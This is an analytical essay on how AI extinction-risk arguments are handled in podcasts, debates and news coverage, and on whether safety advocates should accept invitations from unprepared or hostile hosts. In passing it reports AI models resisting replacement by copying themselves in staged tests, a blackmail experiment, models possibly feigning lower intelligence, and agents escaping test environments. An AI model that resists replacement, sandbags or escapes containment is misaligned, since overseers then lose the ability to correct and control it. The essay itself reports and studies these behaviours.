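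Bartlett also asked why people could not just unplug a dangerous AI. Yampolskiy answered that nobody can unplug a computer virus or Bitcoin, because copies of them run on many machines, and that a superintelligence would expect the attempt. This is a good answer to a question most listeners would want to ask, and neither Fridman nor Rogan had put it so simply.

### What a news site did with the Rogan interview

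Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* (2025) called the conversation a "chilling meditation" and assured readers that the guest, Yampolskiy, is "no casual alarmist." The article quoted no other expert and made some of his claims less accurate.

Yampolskiy told Rogan that the leaders of AI companies are all on record as saying AI will kill everyone, and that they put the chance at around 30%. The first claim is wrong, since several have said only that it might. Gizmodo reported that many leading figures "quietly believe" in a 20 to 30% chance of extinction, then quoted Yampolskiy saying they were on the record.

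The article also quoted his remark that some people think AIs already pretend to be less intelligent than they are, and ended with the claim that this idea should give readers pause. It left out his comment moments earlier that he did not think AI could yet do this kind of strategic planning. The article also skipped simulation theory, so people who read it without playing the episode got less spectacle as well as less nuance.

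### Does more time help?

Long interviews give a guest time to explain and a host time to follow up, but hosts use that time differently. Yampolskiy's interviews with Fridman and Rogan were almost exactly the same length, and Fridman used much more of his to examine the argument. Yampolskiy spent several minutes telling Fridman why checking software is hard, and their exchange about the cameras would probably have been cut from a five-minute news segment. He and Rogan spent half an hour on simulation theory and about 20 minutes mostly on other subjects, including Warren Buffett's diet, lottery winners, fame and people who block roads.

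People who expect the long interview to favor spectacle point out that the guest faces no opponent. Rogan's interview with Yampolskiy supports them. Yampolskiy said that machine learning experts put the risk at 30% in surveys, but the median answer in the largest such survey, from 2023, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. LeCun or Andreessen would have had good reason to object. Rogan did not challenge the figure, and it made Yampolskiy's view sound almost ordinary.

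Claims are rarely checked during the conversation, either. Rogan said that ChatGPT had copied itself to other servers and left messages for its future self when it was about to be replaced, and he offered this as evidence that AI cannot be controlled. He was combining results from tests of several models, in which researchers staged the threat of replacement to see what would happen. The tests are evidence that models may resist being replaced, but a listener would have thought ChatGPT had done this in ordinary use. Yampolskiy, who knows this research well, did not correct him.

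The third complaint is that hosts earn more when they attract more attention. All three shows carry advertising, and Rogan's interview cut to a clothing commercial just after Yampolskiy said AIs might restrict what humans can do. But money can't explain why the three titles are so different. Rogan's audience will play an episode labeled with only a number and a name, whereas Bartlett's staff test titles until they find one that makes people click. Advertising seems to affect how a show presents an interview more than how carefully the host and guest talk.

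### Can software detect the difference?

Three interviews with one guest are too few to show what the format usually does. Classifying thousands of episodes automatically could reveal more. Gupta, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Listening Between the Lines*. They wanted to identify frames, the angles from which speakers present a subject. For example, one podcast may treat climate change as a disaster and another as a business opportunity.

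The study covered about 19,000 episodes from May and June 2020, split into 760,000 passages. An expert corrected a general-purpose language model's labels on 600 passages. A smaller model trained on those 600 then assigned every passage one of six frames: social, health, legal, financial, security or moral. It labeled about 60% social, which the study defines as giving a subject "a human face or an emotional angle."

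That is weak evidence that podcasts prefer emotion to analysis. The model had to choose one of the six frames for every passage, so it probably labeled small talk as social. In a small test, at least a third of the passages it labeled social belonged to another frame. A personal story can also make careful reasoning clearer, as Hinton's did when he used his niece's job to explain how AI could reduce employment.

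The method does show how podcasts frame particular subjects. About 65% of passages mentioning cryptocurrency had a financial frame, while those mentioning Muslims were about 45% moral and 30% security. It could also show whether podcasts present AI mainly as a threat, a business or a moral problem. But the frame doesn't indicate how nuanced a passage is, since one with a security frame could contain a detailed argument about verification or a story about brain surgery.

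In their study of how people and models choose frames, Gupta and colleagues also measured hedging, the use of words such as "might" and "possibly." This measure is closer to nuance because it captures stated uncertainty. However, when Yampolskiy said "It is a possibility," he was hedging a claim he gave no reason to believe. A better classifier would detect reasons and answers to objections, but people would first have to label many examples by hand.

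### Would a debate do better?

A moderated debate guarantees that somebody will object. The best-known one on AI risk took place in Toronto in June 2023, when the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asked whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how AI reasons.

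Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed that AI is an existential threat, and afterward 64% did. LeCun and Mitchell won because the Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains votes, even though almost two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The three-point shift is weak evidence of the quality of either case, since some people may have changed their minds because of a good argument and others because of a good joke, and the vote counts both the same way.

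The debate provided the informed opposition that the Fridman and Rogan interviews most lacked. LeCun faced two knowledgeable opponents, whereas Fridman let most of LeCun's claims stand nine months later. But four speakers and a moderator shared less than two hours, so each had under half an hour. Yampolskiy's argument about checking software would have taken up much of that time.

Debates also discourage speakers from admitting doubt, because a concession can lose them votes. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he might be wrong, and that a superintelligence might be only five times smarter than people instead of a million times. He had no opponent to use these admissions against him. By the test for nuance, a debate should therefore be better than an interview at answering objections and worse at stating uncertainty.

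More debate would not necessarily bring the two sides together. Koçak and colleagues note that opposing experts converged little even after months of structured discussion. But listeners can benefit from hearing a claim challenged even if neither speaker changes position.

A long conversation between two guests who disagree, with no vote at the end, could combine the advantages of both formats. Fridman could have arranged one in 2024, when he interviewed LeCun in March and Yampolskiy in June. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he already argued with LeCun about AI on Facebook and enjoyed it a lot.

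## Should safety advocates accept invitations from unprepared or unsympathetic hosts?

Few shows offer an advocate a long conversation with a well-informed opponent. More often the invitation comes from a single host, and the advocate has to guess whether going on the show will help. An unprepared host knows too little to object and may accept everything the advocate says, as the *Bankless* hosts mostly did with Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unsympathetic host thinks the advocate is wrong, or wants the interview for another purpose, and may mock the argument or steer away from it.

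Unprepared questioners can also shrink the argument by misunderstanding it. In May 2023 a US senator read Sam Altman his own statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and asked if he had jobs in mind. Altman did not correct him and talked about employment, as Miotti, Amadori and Alfour recall in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, their plan for the campaign group ControlAI. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

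Hank Green, a popular science YouTuber, is a mildly unsympathetic host. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us." He still interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his own channel because he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions. ControlAI had paid for an episode of his show *SciShow*, but nobody sponsored this interview.

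Mockery is harder to handle, especially for someone who isn't present. In March 2023, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die. People laughed, and Yudkowsky was not there to explain himself.

### The case for accepting

The broadest argument for accepting comes from a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. *Keep Making AI Safety News* urges advocates to go on any outlet that will have them, including those with hostile reporters. AI often gets a burst of coverage but rarely holds attention for long, so the post puts staying in the news ahead of choosing words carefully. It compares this approach to that of Pete Buttigieg, a Democratic politician who often appears on Fox News.

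Repetition is a better reason for this policy than publicity alone. Miotti and colleagues expect that the average person must see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. If so, several decent interviews on different shows would help people remember the message better than a single excellent one. The number is a rule of thumb from product marketing, though, and they acknowledge that their message is more complicated than an advertisement.

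Hosts unfamiliar with AI risk also reach people who would never look for the subject. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, discussed his book with staff of the magazine The American Conservative in *Nate Soares Warns of Superintelligent AI*. He also appeared on Crooked Media's progressive news podcast *What A Day*, in *Why The Tech World Is Spooked About AI* (2026). The two audiences probably overlap very little, and AI researchers don't usually argue on either show.

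An interview also leaves a record in the guest's own words, so anyone who doubts a later paraphrase can check the recording. *Why Talk to Journalists*, another EA Forum post, describes a CNN article about a suicide involving ChatGPT. In the article, an anonymous former OpenAI employee said that companies were rushing to release products, which connected the death to the wider AI race. The post calls it disingenuous to avoid journalists because their AI coverage is poor, since people who know the subject could improve it. A podcast gives a guest far more room than a sentence in a news story.

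When an advocate declines an invitation, the host can still invite someone else. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* reports that in 2023 the media wanted more interviews with MIRI's spokespeople, especially Yudkowsky, than MIRI could supply. Hosts who could not get them were free to invite someone less careful or someone who disagreed with them.

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who doubts the case that AI could cause human extinction, turned down Scott Alexander's challenge to a public debate in October 2026. Many podcasters had offered to host it, according to Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker replied that live debates seemed confrontational and did not help people find the truth, and Alexander agreed. The following month Pinker presented his doubts on Michael Shermer's podcast, without Alexander, in an episode titled *AI Doomsday Predictions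 Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

### The case for declining

*You're an AI Expert—Not an Influencer*, an essay by a physicist who does outreach for ControlAI, gives the most detailed warning about interviews. It distinguishes influencers, whose audiences care about their opinions on everything, from professionals, whose audiences value their expertise, and argues that AI experts lose credibility when they act like influencers. The essay does not tell advocates to avoid podcasts, but a three-hour conversation about whatever interests the host makes it easy to act like an influencer.

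The essay warns that opponents will search hours of podcast transcripts for a slip and keep repeating it after the guest apologizes. A guest who speaks carefully for almost all of a three-hour interview can therefore become known for a one-minute clip.

One advocate's slip can also hurt other advocates. In the essay's hypothetical example, Steve, an AI expert, posts angrily about a political scandal over Alpine worms. People on the other side stop listening to him, and the AI industry can then dismiss all his colleagues as anti-worm.

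In 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a blog account in the suspect's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among the industry insiders who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers." MIRI wants a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky because, it says, he has too little time and energy to meet demand. Having one would also make MIRI less dependent on one man's reputation.

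A host who agrees with the guest can create a different problem. Max Tegmark, who argued at the Munk Debates that AI is an existential threat, has discussed how to stop superintelligence with Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster who founded the company behind Blaze Media. Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* puts Tegmark's proposals in the headline but quotes Beck as saying that Altman "believes he's creating God." In a separate interview, Beck said that today's technology would have been "horrendous" in Hitler's hands, and Blaze Media's article about it also mentions the Antichrist. Beck's regular listeners may take Tegmark more seriously because Beck does, but people who dislike Beck may dismiss the fear of AI as another of his apocalyptic theories.

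People on the EA Forum disagree about whether such audiences are worth approaching. In a thread under Miller's *Quick takes*, one participant said that the loudest supporters of Trump's movement drown out any reasonable ones. The reply was that this impression came almost entirely from left-leaning news, not from understanding what those supporters value. Neither claim shows how a particular host's audience would respond to an argument about AI.

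A host's steering can also help a guest. The ControlAI essay describes an event where Senator Bernie Sanders asked Geoffrey Hinton about persuasion, and Hinton gave the example of talking a crowd into invading the Capitol. Sanders paused awkwardly and changed the subject, although he probably shared Hinton's politics. According to the essay, Sanders wanted Hinton to speak about AI as a Nobel laureate, not as another political commentator.

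Commenters doubted that staying on topic would be enough. One argued that supposedly neutral experts currently have little influence, and that audiences are good at guessing a speaker's politics anyway. Another noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just attacked effective altruism during a dispute with Anthropic, so AI safety was already partisan. The essay's author answered that the attack showed what happens when experts get involved in politics. That may explain some of the hostility, but a guest who says nothing about politics can still face hostility over a dispute involving a company or movement they are linked to.

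Another worry is that people who hear a weak version of the argument may ignore a better one later. Howe describes many false starts at MIRI in writing for a less technical audience, which suggests that a good version is hard to produce. But MIRI concluded that it had been too cautious. For 2025 it planned to speak sooner and accept some awkwardness, even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording.

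The most fundamental objection is that publicity about AI risk can make the problem worse. A commenter on ControlAI's plan, in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, says that earlier warnings led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. An ambitious listener can hear "this could be the most powerful technology ever" and decide to build it. This concern was stronger when few people with money had heard of AGI. By 2026 the labs no longer needed a podcast to find investors, though a government that learned of the danger might still respond by racing to build AGI.

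### Candor and discipline

MIRI and ControlAI both want to ban the development of superintelligence and refuse to soften that message to seem respectable. MIRI argues in its 2024 communications strategy that other groups already take the diplomatic approach, that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that a mild warning will not persuade governments to do anything as drastic as shutting down frontier AI. MIRI accepts that its staff "may be discounted or uninvited" as a result. It has tried podcasts, opinion articles and interviews with journalists, and keeps using all of them because it cannot easily measure which works.

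In his LessWrong post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that people react very differently to a concern if the speaker seems ashamed of it. By this reasoning, a guest who apologizes for sounding crazy makes an unsympathetic host more likely to dismiss the argument.

ControlAI is equally blunt about extinction but stricter about avoiding other topics. Miotti and colleagues count it as a failure if staff spend time promoting concerns about job losses, AI ethics or autonomous weapons, because they think a vague dislike of AI would produce weak laws that do not stop superintelligence. This approach is poorly suited to a show like *The Diary of a CEO*, whose host wants to know which jobs will survive. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and the effect on relationships. A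 guest who refuses to discuss jobs may therefore lose the audience before getting to the subject of extinction.

### Are hosts too credulous?

Other critics complain instead that hosts give AI danger too much respect. Ed Zitron, a technology writer and podcaster, argues that AI companies lose enormous sums while journalists repeat their executives' claims. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist who wrote a book about Silicon Valley's visions of the future, thinks that predictions of superintelligence rest on bad science. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna regard promises of an AI paradise and fears of an AI apocalypse as two versions of the same hype, and they say both flatter the labs and distract from the harm AI already does.

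Bender and Hanna extended this criticism to politicians. In the notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (November 2026), they say that voters rejected data centers and AI's boosters, but that top Democrats responded by getting closer to the industry and to "'AI safety' grifters."

*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) makes the argument with an analogy to drones. Aviation experts spent years studying whether drones would hit passenger jets or fall on people. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that the country had instead paid bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into humans.

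The analogy is a good argument for hiring people with experience of ordinary safety work. As an argument about extinction, it is circular, because its premise is that superintelligence is as far-fetched as a dog with thumbs. By September 2026, AI agents had already broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Those incidents do not show that AI will kill everyone, but they give the concern some factual basis, which the dog scenario lacks.

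The critics are right about many interviews. Joe Rogan let Roman Yampolskiy exaggerate what surveys of experts had found, and *Bankless* featured Yudkowsky weeks before it brought on an opponent. Some advocates also exploit fear to get attention. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel covers AI safety, told an audience of creators that his video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment had flopped at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views.

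Advocates have a better reply to the claim that they are marketing for the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI companies, though he conceded that many in the movement risk being too close to them. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI spend money attacking "doomers," which would be strange if both companies thought the warnings helped sell their products. The same groups say that the regulation advocates want would favor Anthropic, so the claim could be more accurate for Anthropic than for other labs. However, Jacob Coxon gave up equity to leave Anthropic, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026).

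None of this makes the warnings true, since a sincere person can be wrong. Showing that a critic has been wrong before wouldn't help much either. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu examines the accuracy of forecasts by Zitron, the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had seen. Bad forecasts would be a reason to trust Zitron less about AI's progress, but Rogan would still have failed to check Yampolskiy's number.

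Skeptics have sympathetic hosts too. On his show Dreaming Against The Machine, Becker discussed "resurgent claims of AI doom" with the computer scientist Cal Newport (*The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport*, 2026). In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) gave Kaplan an episode to explain what the escaped agents did and did not show. Listeners who want to hear either side answer a knowledgeable opponent have to find other shows.

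### A way to decide

An advocate can compare these considerations with a simple inequality. Accept the invitation if

*p* × *a* − *q* × *b* > *d*

where *p* is the share of listeners the interview would persuade, *q* is the share it would put off, and *a* and *b* are how much each kind of listener matters. The last term, *d*, is the same calculation for whatever happens if the advocate declines.

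Suppose a show has a million listeners, and the advocate would persuade 4% of them and put off 2%. Each listener put off counts 1.5 times as much as each one persuaded, because people who dismiss the subject may be harder to reach later. The left side is then 0.04 − (1.5 × 0.02) = 0.01, equivalent to persuading 10,000 people. All these numbers are invented. The table shows how the decision depends on who would replace the advocate.

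| If the advocate declines | Persuaded | Put off | *d* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host covers another subject | 0% | 0% | 0 | Accept |
| A less careful advocate appears | 3% | 4% | −0.03 | Accept |
| A better explainer appears | 6% | 2% | 0.03 | Decline |

If the host would otherwise cover another subject, the advocate should accept as long as losing a listener does less than twice as much harm as persuading one does good. If someone who can explain the subject better is available, the advocate should suggest that person instead.

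Nobody has measured *p* or *q* for a real episode. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, 79% of people said they had become more concerned after spending an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic AI risks. Using 79% for *p* would justify accepting almost any invitation. Even if the interview put off everyone else, declining would make sense only if a lost listener mattered nearly four times as much as a persuaded one. But the participants were reporting their own change of mind, and they had read material designed to inform them rather than listened to a host joke about the subject.

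The weights are also unknown, and they depend on what the advocate wants. ControlAI asks its email subscribers to contact lawmakers, and about 2% do so each time. If all 40,000 people persuaded in the example signed up and responded at the same rate, they would send about 800 messages. The real number would probably be lower, since existing subscribers chose to join. A single congressional aide in the audience could matter more than all 40,000 people.

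The inequality also leaves out people who never hear the interview but might write Tegmark off for appearing with Beck. In the example, putting off about 6,700 such people would cancel the whole gain. A notorious show is therefore riskier than its own audience's reaction would suggest.

An informed host who disagrees may be a better choice than a friendly one who knows nothing. Listeners who hear objections answered have less reason to abandon the argument when they meet those objections later. Soares began his tour for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by speaking with many kinds of interviewer, including a host from a foreign policy institute (Bateman and Soares, *Will AI Kill Us All?*, 2025). An advocate with several invitations can reasonably put informed skeptics near the top of the list.

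### How guests prepare

Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, practiced explaining AI risk to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He found that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" meant nothing to them, but "I think we might all die" made them ask to hear more. Howe describes more systematic work at MIRI, where one writer tried services that test messages quickly and the communications manager held long conversations with people who knew different amounts about AI.

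A guest needs a one-minute version of the argument in case the host interrupts or an editor keeps only one answer. The guest could say, "Companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than any person, and they can't check what goals it will end up with. If the goals are wrong, it might kill us before we can correct it, so governments should stop anyone from building it until we know how to do so safely." The host can question each of these claims, so the guest should know which one is hardest to defend.

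Most objections are predictable. Hosts ask why anyone couldn't unplug the system, why it would want to harm people, and whether the warning is marketing. The ControlAI essay has a useful rule for choosing answers: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." It recommends answering questions about the economy by summarizing the main positions and then explaining that uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse than any economic loss. That works only for listeners who already think the danger is likely enough to matter, so a guest talking to anyone else first has to argue that it is. The essay recommends answering questions about unrelated politics by saying that they are outside the guest's expertise.

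The Nexus Project, which works against antisemitism, does not endorse appearing with hosts who spread antisemitic conspiracy theories. For politicians who go anyway, its *So You Want to Go on a Provocative Podcast* recommends, "Know the terrain. Control the frame." This advice is also relevant to AI safety advocates. For them, knowing the terrain means listening to several earlier episodes, including one with a guest the host disliked. Controlling the frame means correcting a false premise before answering, which Altman failed to do with the senator.

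Guests also need something specific to ask of listeners. Readers of Coxon's posts asked what they were supposed to do, whereas the notes to Soares's *What A Day* interview included a request to call Congress and the number to dial. ControlAI's website has a tool for writing to lawmakers, which Miotti and colleagues say more than 30,000 people have used to send over 200,000 messages. A guest can ask the host beforehand to put a link to a tool like this in the episode description, so that listeners don't have to remember the web address.

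Before recording, the guest should ask for written permission to publish the complete conversation, or at least the full answer to any question the show clips. If the host refuses, the guest should weigh that in deciding whether to accept the invitation. Most people who see a misleading clip will never look for the original, but a journalist or another host considering the guest can check it.
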